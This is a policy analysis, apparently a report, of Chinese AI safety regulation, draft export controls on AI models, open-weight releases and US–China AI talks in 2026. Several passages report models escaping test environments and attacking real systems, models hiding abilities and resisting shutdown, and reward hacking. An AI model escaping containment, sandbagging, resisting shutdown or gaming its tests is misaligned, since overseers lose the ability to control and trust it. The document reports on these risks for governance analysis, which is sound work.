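The documents that can stop a launch cover severe risks the least, partly because of how the CAC has chosen to regulate. Since issuing its rules on generative AI, the CAC has not hurried to add more binding law and has kept its influence through TC260's yearly frameworks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. For now, a lab that ignores the box on shutdown can still get its filing.

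### A change in official language

Chinese officials have called for "controllable" AI for years. Xi went further at the World AI Conference in July 2026, saying that AI should "always remain under human control" and directly mentioning loss of control (*shikong*). In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote that this was Xi's first known use of the term for AI in particular. He had raised the danger in January at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group noted in the same forum that leaders used to leave safety to the end of their speeches. Lu linked the change to Chinese models getting closer to the frontier, which made the danger seem less distant and gave Beijing a reason to show foreign audiences that it shared their concerns.

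Days later, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's servers. A commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, told the world's leading AI companies to fit their models with guardrails and presented the incident as proof that America's market-led approach was dangerous. Talk of losing control of AI was therefore useful for criticising a rival as well as for preparing to regulate Chinese labs.

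The CAC's warning followed on 1 September. Guangming Online's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) lists the five risks that Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the agency's cybersecurity bureau, described to state television. One was "extreme loss of control". Wang referred to recent cases in which models had escaped their test environments and attacked real systems. Another was misuse. Here Wang included AI making biology and genetics accessible to more people, but treated this as a research ethics problem and did not mention weapons.

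Wang also accused unnamed countries of publishing false test reports to smear other countries' models. Foreign tests are some of the best public evidence of what Chinese models can do, but an official who regards them as propaganda is unlikely to make a lab act on the results.

The security services also became involved that month. State Security Minister Chen Yixin warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure, and called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*, an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, attributes the shift in Beijing largely to the hacking ability of the best models.

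Fear of foreign AI models that can hack could lead the Chinese state to restrict dangerous models at home or to encourage labs to build better ones for defence, so it does not necessarily make the labs more cautious. In August, when some American labs were slowing releases over security risks, Chinese labs were tuning open-weight models to be better at cyber tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

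Officials have said much less about biological weapons. On 15 September a reporter asked the foreign ministry how China assessed the risk that someone would use AI to make them. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, cited the new framework and the need to prevent loss of control but did not discuss biological weapons, according to Yicai's transcript.

The starkest language came in a November essay on global governance in *Qiushi*. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people had not intended and might even threaten human survival. The passage is short and comes after deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. A follow-up on the journal's website called for safety red lines that nobody may cross and reasonable room for industry to experiment, but it did not specify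 the red lines.

A law could turn this language into duties. The NDRC, the planning agency, promised in July to speed up work on an AI law, according to Sina. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official in its high-technology department, promised safety standards for a model's whole life cycle, Phoenix's news site reports. Developers would have to manage risks better and disclose dangers, incidents and vulnerabilities. Wang also offered transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can experiment under relaxed rules.

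The announcement did not make clear whether labs would disclose these things to the public or only to the government. If the rules on software vulnerabilities are a guide, the government would hear first. The law also may not come soon. The State Council had listed AI legislation in its work plans for 2023 and 2024, and Caixin noted the day after Wang spoke that China still had no national AI law.

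Legal scholars disagree about how detailed the law should be. A draft from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would require providers to assess their models' risks before and during deployment. Scholars at Nanjing University proposed a short law of general principles in April, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Under such a law, the CAC and TC260 would still have to write any requirement to test for severe risks.

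### The case for mandatory safety policies

Regulators may not need a new law to make labs manage severe risks. Zhang and colleagues propose two additions to the existing filing process. Providers already have to keep records on their training data, labelling and plans for monitoring the service. Regulators could require this file to include a frontier safety policy, with several thresholds beyond what the current model can do. They could also add tests for catastrophic risks to the 31 categories, perhaps by requiring labs to run Shanghai AI Lab's evaluations and report the results. A lab that failed to do either would not get its launch approved. In the toy model, the permit that already makes w1 high would then raise w2 as well.

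The proposal follows China's existing system for disaster management, which is divided into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Safety policies fall under prevention and repeated testing under monitoring. Zhang and colleagues compare such tests to the seismic network that gives early warning of earthquakes. Regulators could let each lab choose its own thresholds, as California does, or set them centrally.

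The voluntary approach has a poor record. By December 2025, eight of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not published the framework they had promised. Zhang and colleagues also cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. A mandate would not put Chinese labs at an unusual disadvantage, because California has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework since January 2026, and New York will do the same from January 2027.

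The filing process, however, covers only public services. In a *Science* article that AI Safety in China summarised, Chinese legal scholars and co-authors from Alibaba and DeepSeek described the country's rules as exempting research and the open release of models. They recommended more caution with frontier models. A mandate attached to filing would cover DeepSeek's app but would not, by itself, cover the weights DeepSeek releases publicly or models that a lab uses only internally.

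#### Growth comes first

Officials might reject the proposal because they want the industry to grow. Framework 3.0 puts innovation first, and the NDRC has promised to reduce compliance burdens. Local governments have similar priorities. Graylin and colleagues report that Beijing assesses regional leaders on jobs, the tax base, innovation and social stability. If a city's best-known start-up delays a model for another month of biological tests, local leaders gain nothing on the first three measures.

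Yet strict checks before launch have not stopped the industry so far. Kristy Loke, one of Graylin's co-authors, points out that DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were all released under the 2023 rules. Severe-risk tests would add to the cost, but officials have already shown they will make labs pay for checks they consider important.

#### Who would do the testing?

A shortage of qualified testers is a more serious obstacle. Provincial officials can judge a chatbot's answers about politics, but they would need specialists to judge whether its instructions for growing a virus would work. Paul Triolo, another co-author, considers Shanghai AI Lab perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in China, but found little public evidence that it can demand access to other companies' models before release or that its findings affect approvals. The lab also builds frontier models, so it would be examining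 its competitors.

Labs could hire outside assessors, which Chinese standards allow. But regulators would still need to tell a good assessment from a superficial one, and TC260's account of models that hide their abilities shows how hard that is. If officials could check only whether a safety policy existed, the mandate would reward labs for writing policies rather than for testing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal depends on good evaluations and honest reporting.

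#### What officials mean by control

Arcesati notes that "control" in Chinese AI policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. People close to the regulators told Graylin and colleagues that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. If regulators understand safety this way, the CAC could use a new power over safety policies to impose more content rules, for example by defining a dangerous capability as one that threatens social stability.

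Both accounts date from the summer. The CAC's September remarks about models escaping their test environments, and TC260's description of resistance to shutdown, clearly concern how AI systems behave, not the politics of their answers. They make it much harder to argue that Chinese regulators see only political risks. But officials have not yet changed what they check. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China predicted in DigiChina's forum that Xi's speech would lead to more testing of models' abilities before release, but none of the official announcements from September to November made such tests compulsory.

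### Do any of the labs' safety steps come from state pressure?

State pressure would be the best explanation for a safety step if officials had asked for it, the lab acted soon afterwards, and the lab had no other strong reason to act. None of the labs' known steps against severe risks meets all three conditions.

The closest example is MiniMax's block on writing viruses and phishing software, which the CAC praised in its 2026 campaign notice. Officials evidently wanted the block and checked it. However, the regulator's own notice is the only evidence, and it does not show whether MiniMax introduced the block because of the campaign. Ordinary viruses and phishing also fall short of mass harm.

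Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 in August is a more serious safeguard. It came a month after Xi's speech but before the CAC's warning, and no report mentions an official request. Anthropic had already set an example by restricting Mythos. Z.ai also had a commercial reason to stage the release. It was presenting the model as a tool for defenders, and giving security partners access first made that claim more believable.

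Foreign testers gave Moonshot a more specific reason to act than Chinese officials did. The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3 got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August. The CAC's warning a few weeks later named no Chinese model. When Moonshot curbed the use of its models for cyberattacks in October, it could have been responding to the British test, the CAC's warning, or customers who had read about the test.

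Labs also have commercial reasons to do some safety work. In October Concordia AI reported on DeepSeek's efforts against reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. This is an early and mild form of the behaviour that TC260 describes, but DeepSeek would want to prevent it even without state pressure, since programmers will not pay for an agent that cheats on its tests. Researchers' own concerns probably explain part of Z.ai's framework for open-weight models, which its staff wrote with Concordia, although the company was also late in meeting a commitment it had made in Seoul.

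Official pressure may have contributed to all of these steps. Its effect on cybersecurity is nearly impossible to isolate, because officials, customers and foreign critics all want the same thing. If state pressure were strong, its effect should be easiest to see in work on biological risks and loss of control, because few customers will pay a lab to check whether its model could help make a pathogen or resist shutdown. However, Graylin and colleagues found that the labs gave little priority to biological and chemical misuse and almost none to loss of control. They were writing before the September warnings, and some labs may send test results only to regulators. But when CAC officials visited DeepSeek and Moonshot that month, the questions that became public were about leaked data.

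## Will the strongest Chinese models stay open?

In September 2026 the CAC was investigating whether Chinese data had left the country through AI models. A month later MOFCOM proposed draft rules that would require a lab to get a licence before transferring its most advanced models abroad, but would grant one automatically if the lab released the weights to everyone. Beijing is therefore building the means to close the models, but is not closing them yet. For now, commercial pressure is at least as likely as state pressure to make a lab keep its best model to itself.

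### Why labs publish weights and why some stop

Chinese labs turned to open weights when they were behind. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the most powerful chips for training language models, and a month later OpenAI released ChatGPT. Meinhardt and colleagues call these twin shocks. Chinese labs rushed to produce their own models, and open-weight models soon dominated.

A lab with few chips has a reason to publish its model's weights. Running a popular model takes a lot of computing power, and once the weights are public, other companies can supply it. Publishing also wins customers who would never send their data to a server in China, because they can run the model on their own machines. Webster (2026) adds in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot compete with closed American models on price and on the freedom to customise.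 Open releases may also help with recruitment, since many engineers like to work on something their peers can inspect and use.

These advantages shrink as a lab catches up. Anyone can host an open-weight model and charge less than its developer, because the host did not pay to train it. This competition matters more to a company with shareholders to satisfy. Z.ai and MiniMax have had them since January, and Moonshot hopes to have them soon. Alibaba earns money when customers run Qwen on its cloud, but they can run open-weight Qwen models on a rival's cloud instead.

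Alibaba fit this pattern in November, when it kept Qwen4-Max closed but opened smaller Qwen4 models. It still reaches developers through the small models and can charge for the big one. The draft export controls, which had come out a month before Qwen4-Max, may have influenced Alibaba, but a commercial motive more easily explains why it acted differently from Moonshot. The same draft applied to Moonshot, which posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro earlier in November, and MOFCOM had promised automatic licences for open releases.

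### From private talks to a public draft

According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, MOFCOM had been talking since June with labs including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their models, both open and closed. The NDRC was also involved. Options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The only written proposal known at the time came from a round table of legal scholars and had no official status.

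Reuters broke the story on 7 July. Its later report, in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), says the talks included models the companies had not yet released. The US had recently set a precedent. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) notes that the US Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's latest products in June because of their hacking abilities, then lifted them. The day after the Reuters story, Shen's *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) reported policy analysts' warnings that regulation might soon change because models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were rapidly closing the gap with the frontier.

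On 17 July, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers thought this settled the matter. Webster disagreed, because Xi had also called for security and controllability, in the second of his four points, and Chinese leaders have long insisted on having both development and security. The 2023 rules on generative AI give the two "equal emphasis". Webster concluded in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them.

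The talks seem to have continued after the speech. On 22 July, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that MOFCOM was consulting AI and semiconductor companies about controls that would also cover training data and chip designs.

MOFCOM and the science ministry published the result on 16 October as Announcement No. 48. The labs had some influence on it. Two lawyers who took part in the discussions told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, that officials kept revising the technical criteria for AI as the industry developed and adopted many of the companies' suggestions. The account was defending the policy, so it had reason to stress how much officials had listened. Still, the exemptions are broad and much closer to what an exporter would want than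 the strictest option from the summer was.

### What the draft would control

China has a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains that companies can freely export any technology not in the catalogue, though they have to register the contract. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) added battery technologies in July 2025. *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, a translation by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, interprets this as a sign of confidence that China leads the world in them.

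The new draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the others in biomedicine and solar power. The main provisions on AI, as MOFCOM's questions and answers and Yuyuan Tantian describe them, are:

| Treatment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | AI that generates and mutates malicious code; models trained on "core data"; agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work |
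| Licence needed | Large models above set thresholds; models trained on "important data"; agents above a set level of performance; AI-assisted discovery of software flaws |
| Automatic licence | Open-sourcing AI technology; installing a model on the company's own cloud abroad; joint research using foreign resources; work on international standards |
| No control | Access through an API, app or website; lightweight models on users' devices; technology already public through open release or academic papers |

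"Core" and "important" data are the two most sensitive classes in Chinese data law. A model trained on either would fall under the controls whatever its size.

An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. MOFCOM exempts API access from licensing because the technology stays where it is, even if the users are abroad. A Chinese lab needs a licence to install a restricted model in a foreign bank's data centre, because that moves the technology. If the lab installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad, it can get the licence automatically, since MOFCOM considers the risk easier to control there.

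These rules would restrict closed models less than open ones, at least on paper. A lab could sell access to a closed flagship model worldwide without a licence, but would need an automatic licence to publish the weights. China's domestic rules instead favour open models, whose release is exempt from filing.

MOFCOM gave safety as one reason for the controls. It warned that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could use AI-written malicious code against critical infrastructure, and said the controls would help keep AI under human control. But most of the criteria for large models concern size, rank or sensitive data. The draft would also prohibit exports of some technology involving pathogens, but MOFCOM listed that under biomedicine and did not connect it to AI models.

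#### A duty already in force

Labs do not have to wait for the final catalogue to deal with MOFCOM. Since 16 October, Announcement No. 48 has required companies to register before they export any of the listed technologies, including exports that they had begun but not completed. They have to register if they:

- transfer ownership of the technology abroad;
- license technology in China for use abroad;
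- come under the ownership or actual control of a foreign entity;
- fall into another category that MOFCOM announces.

The form covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The third trigger would give officials early warning of another sale like that of Manus.

Through registration, officials will learn which labs are sending what abroad before they decide how strict the final rules should be, though MOFCOM does not have to approve anything. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and MOFCOM does not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December.

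### Which models would need a licence?

Yuyuan Tantian gives three thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ operations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or abilities that place the model in the world's top ten. Meeting any one of them appears to be enough for a model to be restricted. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that models above 2 trillion parameters would be restricted and mentions no other condition.

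Consider an invented model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Like many large Chinese models, it is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 40 billion. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, roughly two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. That gives:

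6 × 40 billion × 30 trillion = 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about a fourteenth of the compute threshold. The model is also only half the size that would trigger the parameter test. If it ranked eighth in the world, however, the lab would still need a licence to export it. A few variations show how the tests interact:

| Total parameters | Active parameters | Training compute | World rank | Licence? |
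|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 40 billion | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | 15th | No |
| 1 trillion | 40 billion | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | 8th | Yes, because of rank |
| 2.4 trillion | 40 billion | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | 15th | Yes, because of size |
| 1.5 trillion | 600 billion | 1.08 × 10²⁶ | 15th | Yes, because of compute |

The compute test would rarely be decisive for a lab with few chips. With 40 billion active parameters, the invented model would have to train on more than 400 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts many problems and learns from its successes. Even if MOFCOM counts that stage, it would have to use about thirteen times as much computing as all the earlier training for this model to reach the threshold.

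The parameter test is easier to trigger, and at least one open model already exceeds it. According to the Korean forum post, Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters. The draft would not apply to that model, because its weights are already public, but it would apply to a successor of the same size. A lab could avoid this test by building a smaller model and training it longer.

The ranking is much harder to plan around. A lab can count its parameters before training starts, but it cannot know how its model will rank until competitors have released theirs. The rank also depends on the benchmark, and neither MOFCOM's questions and answers nor Yuyuan Tantian's explanation names one. Neither source indicates whether several versions of one company's model would each take a place. If each version counted, a few American companies could fill the top ten with variants and leave a strong Chinese model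 unrestricted.

The ranking does have an advantage for officials, who don't need to update it as models improve. A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow, while a top-ten test always covers about the same number. MOFCOM also promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, so a model that needs a licence at launch may not need one a year later.

### Is a first open release an export?

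MOFCOM exempts technology that is already public. The exemption protects every model whose weights are online today, but it is unclear whether it covers a lab's first release of new weights. Those weights are not public until the lab posts them, and posting them makes them available worldwide.

MOFCOM's answers suggest that it would count an open release as an export, because it listed open-sourcing among the "technology exports" that qualify for automatic licences. Caixin reads the draft the same way and reports that labs could get automatic licences for future open releases.

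It is less clear whether the interim registration duty covers open release, which is not among its listed triggers. The closest trigger is licensing technology for use abroad, since an open licence such as MIT's gives foreigners permission to use the model. But the registration form has fields for a recipient, a destination and a price, and a free download has no particular recipient or destination. The general definition of a technology export, as Geopolitechs explains it, covers transfers through trade, investment, or economic and technological cooperation. A lawyer could argue that posting a file for anyone to download is none of these.

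Some labs apparently chose not to test the argument. Yuyuan Tantian reported a week after the announcement that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed their open releases and overseas licensing. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) calls this an "approval", but the Chinese account describes only a registration. That account also mentions open release and overseas licensing together, so the companies may have registered because of commercial licences they were granting abroad. The legal question is therefore unsettled under the interim rules, though MOFCOM's intention for the final rules is fairly clear.

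If open release counts as an export, it would need a licence, even if that licence were automatic. MOFCOM promised that companies could "basically" export as soon as they reported, and the word "basically" leaves it some room to delay. Officials could also stop a particular model by withdrawing the automatic treatment, without a new law.

#### What if the technology is prohibited?

A lawyer quoted by Yuyuan Tantian said that companies could apply for licences to export restricted technologies but could not export prohibited ones at all. If so, the automatic licence for open releases would not cover a model that MOFCOM considered a prohibited tool for generating malicious code.

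Most capable coding models can write some malicious code, as CAICT's tests in 2025 showed. MOFCOM could therefore block the open release of almost any strong general model if it interpreted the prohibition broadly. If it interpreted the prohibition narrowly, only systems built for attack would be covered. MOFCOM's own statements favour the narrow reading. It promised that the vast majority of AI technologies would remain freely exportable, and it described the prohibited item as AI that autonomously drives the generation and mutation of malicious code.

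The draft export controls could affect Z.ai's models because they would restrict AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, which is what Z.ai promoted GLM-5.3 for. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the weights of GLM-5.3 were already public in October, so the controls should not reach them. The controls could still apply to a stronger successor if its weights had not yet been released.

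### Openness, tiers or closure

The best evidence for continued openness is what labs and officials have done since October. Under the interim rules, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, perhaps the world's strongest open-weight model, within weeks of unveiling it. State media have presented open release as China's answer to American restrictions. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) quotes analysts who called the revision a routine update for a country that now exports technology as well as importing it, and who said it would not impede exchange with other countries.

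China would also lose influence by closing the models. Start-ups and research institutions around the world have built on them, and many could move to American or European alternatives. In her Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that closing the models could hurt those users even more than China's own industry. She does not expect Beijing to cut off the supply now, but thinks it is making clear that it can.

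Tiered control is the least speculative forecast, because the draft already uses tiers. Under it, MOFCOM would leave most technology alone, approve open releases automatically, examine some foreign installations and forbid a few exports. It could tighten these rules gradually, perhaps first by excluding the top-ranked models from automatic licensing or by making labs wait some months before they publish. Officials could do either and still praise open source, since smaller and older models would remain free to download.

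The case for closure depends on the summer's talks and on the models' growing ability to hack. In those talks, officials discussed keeping the most capable future models in China. We can't infer from praise for today's open models how officials would treat one that could break into Chinese infrastructure as easily as foreign infrastructure. Officials may also become less willing to share models if China takes the lead. While China is behind, it loses little by sharing, and it gains users. A clear lead would give officials something to protect, and CSET interpreted the battery controls as an attempt to protect one.

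However, officials could have chosen closure in October but chose automatic licences instead. By then, the CAC and TC260 had warned about models escaping human control, and Z.ai had advertised a model that found thousands of software flaws. Tiered control, with most releases still open, looks the most likely outcome for the next year or so. A serious cyberattack traced to a Chinese open-weight model could change that quickly.

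Openness could also decline without state action. If Moonshot and Z.ai followed Alibaba and sold their flagships only as services, the strongest Chinese models would be closed even if MOFCOM granted every licence. DeepSeek is probably the least exposed to commercial pressure to do the same, because its founder controls it, so a forecast for Chinese open models as a group can be wrong about individual labs.

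### Would closed models be safer?

The developer of a closed model can still block abusers and repair safeguards after release. For a model that could help cause mass harm, this is a strong argument against publishing the weights.

The safety benefit of closing a model depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. They already have Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 and will keep them whatever MOFCOM decides. Withholding the next model would deny them little if it is only slightly better, but it could matter a great deal if that model is the first that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen.

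Determined users can get around restrictions on closed services too, as the Chinese labs' alleged use of Claude through resellers suggests. A ban on foreign access would not prevent misuse inside China, and foreigners could still try to use the models through Chinese accounts.

Closing the strongest models, however, would mean losing outside scrutiny. Yuyuan Tantian argues that training a top model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, but testing one for dangers costs far less. With open weights, universities, small companies and governments can look for problems, reproduce one another's findings and build safety tools. This is a good argument that openness helps people find flaws, but it doesn't show that openness helps fix them. If a tester discovers that a published model gives useful help with a biological weapon, everyone who has downloaded it can still get that help.

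Outside scrutiny is especially valuable for Chinese models because the labs publish so little about their own tests for severe risks. With open weights, foreign institutes can remove a model's safeguards to measure what a skilled attacker could get from it. Through an API, they could test only the protected version, and the developer could notice the tests, block the account or change the model halfway through.

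A lab could avoid much of this trade-off by giving outside testers the weights before deciding whether to publish them. Z.ai did something similar with its staged release of GLM-5.3, though its partners were security companies looking for software flaws rather than independent evaluators. For models much stronger than any already public, delaying release in this way is probably safer than releasing immediately. For weaker models, the benefit of scrutiny seems to outweigh the small amount of extra help to attackers.

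MOFCOM's draft does not make that distinction. It sorts most large models by compute, size and rank, which roughly indicate ability but are poor measures of danger. A small model trained on virology papers could be more dangerous than a much larger general one, yet meet none of the three criteria. MOFCOM also did not mention a safety evaluation as a condition for the automatic licence, so a lab could report an open release and go ahead without testing the model for severe risks. If officials later restrict foreign access but require no testing, outsiders would lose much of their ability to examine the models, and nobody in China would be obliged to examine them instead.

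## Will Chinese labs keep taking part in international safety work?

Foreign testers can examine an open-weight model without its developer's help, but they need the developer's cooperation to learn what tests it ran before release or to agree on when a model is too dangerous to publish. Chinese labs have offered little such cooperation directly. Most contact goes through ministries, universities, state-backed institutes and the social enterprise Concordia AI. Pressure from both Beijing and Washington makes this unlikely to change soon.

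| Channel | Who usually takes part | Role of Chinese frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| Talks between governments | Diplomats, trade officials, technology ministries | None reported |
| Meetings of scientists | Academics, former officials, heads of institutes | Mainly Shanghai AI Lab |
| Direct work by companies | Labs, often with a nonprofit or other go-between | Some pledges and papers; no known shared tests with a foreign lab |

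### Meetings of scientists

The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023 and later met in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Signatories of its statements include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. Participants sign as individuals, so the statements do not bind any lab or government.

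Other unofficial talks, which diplomats call Track II, bring together researchers and former officials. David Edelman has spent seven years in one such US–China dialogue on AI and national security. It continued through the two years after May 2024 in which the governments held no formal talks on AI risks. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Edelman discusses the two countries' shared concern about AI-assisted cyber and biological threats.

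Concordia AI held a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Its subjects included open-weight models and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Concordia AI lists five speakers in its summary: Bengio, the American scholar Alondra Nelson, the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zhou Bowen, who heads Shanghai AI Lab. Zhou's state-backed lab is the only frontier lab represented among them. Staff from DeepSeek or Alibaba may have attended without appearing in the summary.

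### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China presented this association to foreigners in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab, the only frontier lab among its known members. The association gets its state backing through members such as CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab, but is not itself a government agency.

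Britain's AI Security Institute employs its own testers and has examined models from several countries. The Chinese association is a network that relies on its members for any testing, and it can't demand access to a company's model. Singer, Elmgren and Guest, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, thought its main job was to represent China in international discussions.

The association's most substantial product so far appears to be the revised safety commitments of July 2025. The association also gives foreign institutes a point of contact. A British official who wants to compare testing methods with Chinese experts can now approach it without speaking to DeepSeek. This is convenient for both governments, but the official would learn only what the association's members know about DeepSeek's models.

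### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has its headquarters in the city. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. The other founding members include Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

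The founding agreement commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter and to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". Xi Jinping announced the organisation the next day at the World AI Conference and presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended both events, told the conference that AI cannot be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

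China clearly wants to use this organisation to raise its standing, particularly among countries that want access to AI but have no frontier labs. It is less clear what the organisation will do about severe risks. Xinhua's two reports describe broad aims but no tests, technical standards or duties for developers. The organisation's members are governments, so a Chinese lab would presumably take part as an adviser or as a supplier of models and training. Neither role would require the lab to disclose what its models can do.

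### From Geneva to Beijing

The Chinese and American governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists the agencies that attended, but no companies. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, supported by the science and industry ministries, the NDRC and the CAC. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side.

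The meeting produced no joint statement or project. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American limits on AI chips. Melanie Hart, a former State Department official, later complained that Beijing had used its meetings with the Biden administration mainly to gather information and had often sent diplomats without technical expertise (Axios, *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*, 2026). The list of agencies partly supports her complaint about expertise, since diplomats were in charge, but bodies that regulate AI also took part.

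In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with producing this agreement. Official contact on AI risks then stopped until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue.

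Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the new talks as an effort to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. An agreement to do that would affect Chinese labs more than American ones, because most Chinese labs publish their model weights. The labs with the most to lose would depend on officials to represent them.

Specialists disagreed about whether the talks were worth holding. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that Chinese models would soon match the best American ones at hacking, and that people could misuse either country's models to cause catastrophic harm anywhere. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations expected Beijing to negotiate in bad faith, and in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* he recommended a narrow dialogue combined with "maximum pressure" through export controls.

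Chinese scholars also favoured a narrow agenda. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and proposed joint exercises, a way to communicate about incidents and technical exchanges on evaluating models. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted both countries to share methods for testing models and reporting incidents, but warned that China would not accept frameworks that Washington had defined alone. Most of these proposals would need cooperation from the labs, which have the best information about their models.

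### The autumn 2026 talks

The US and China first held the new dialogue in September, during the eighth round of their trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that MOFCOM's spokesperson called it the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. Some headlines described it as the two countries' first AI dialogue, although they had already held AI talks in Geneva.

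The Chinese Foreign Ministry led the AI talks in 2024. In 2026 they took place within the trade talks, and the commerce ministry (MOFCOM), which was then preparing export controls on Chinese models, announced them. This could make the AI talks more practical, because trade officials can exchange concessions. It could also tie safety to disputes over chips and tariffs, so that a quarrel over either would interrupt the safety talks as well as the trade talks.

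After Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents both governments' statements, which differ slightly. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and expected the next exchange "by November". The Chinese government kept the term "AI" and put the exchange "in November".

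The incident channel is the most concrete result. A Chinese negotiator told Yuyuan Tantian that the two countries planned to work on specific issues in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggests starting with a shared definition of a major risk. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to report.

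Bessent discussed similar topics in a speech in New York on 10 November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them. A week later, neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

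The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap* says that the leaders' support "produces a channel rather than a process" unless each government has agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up. China has this problem because nobody outside the labs has clear authority to test for severe risks before release.

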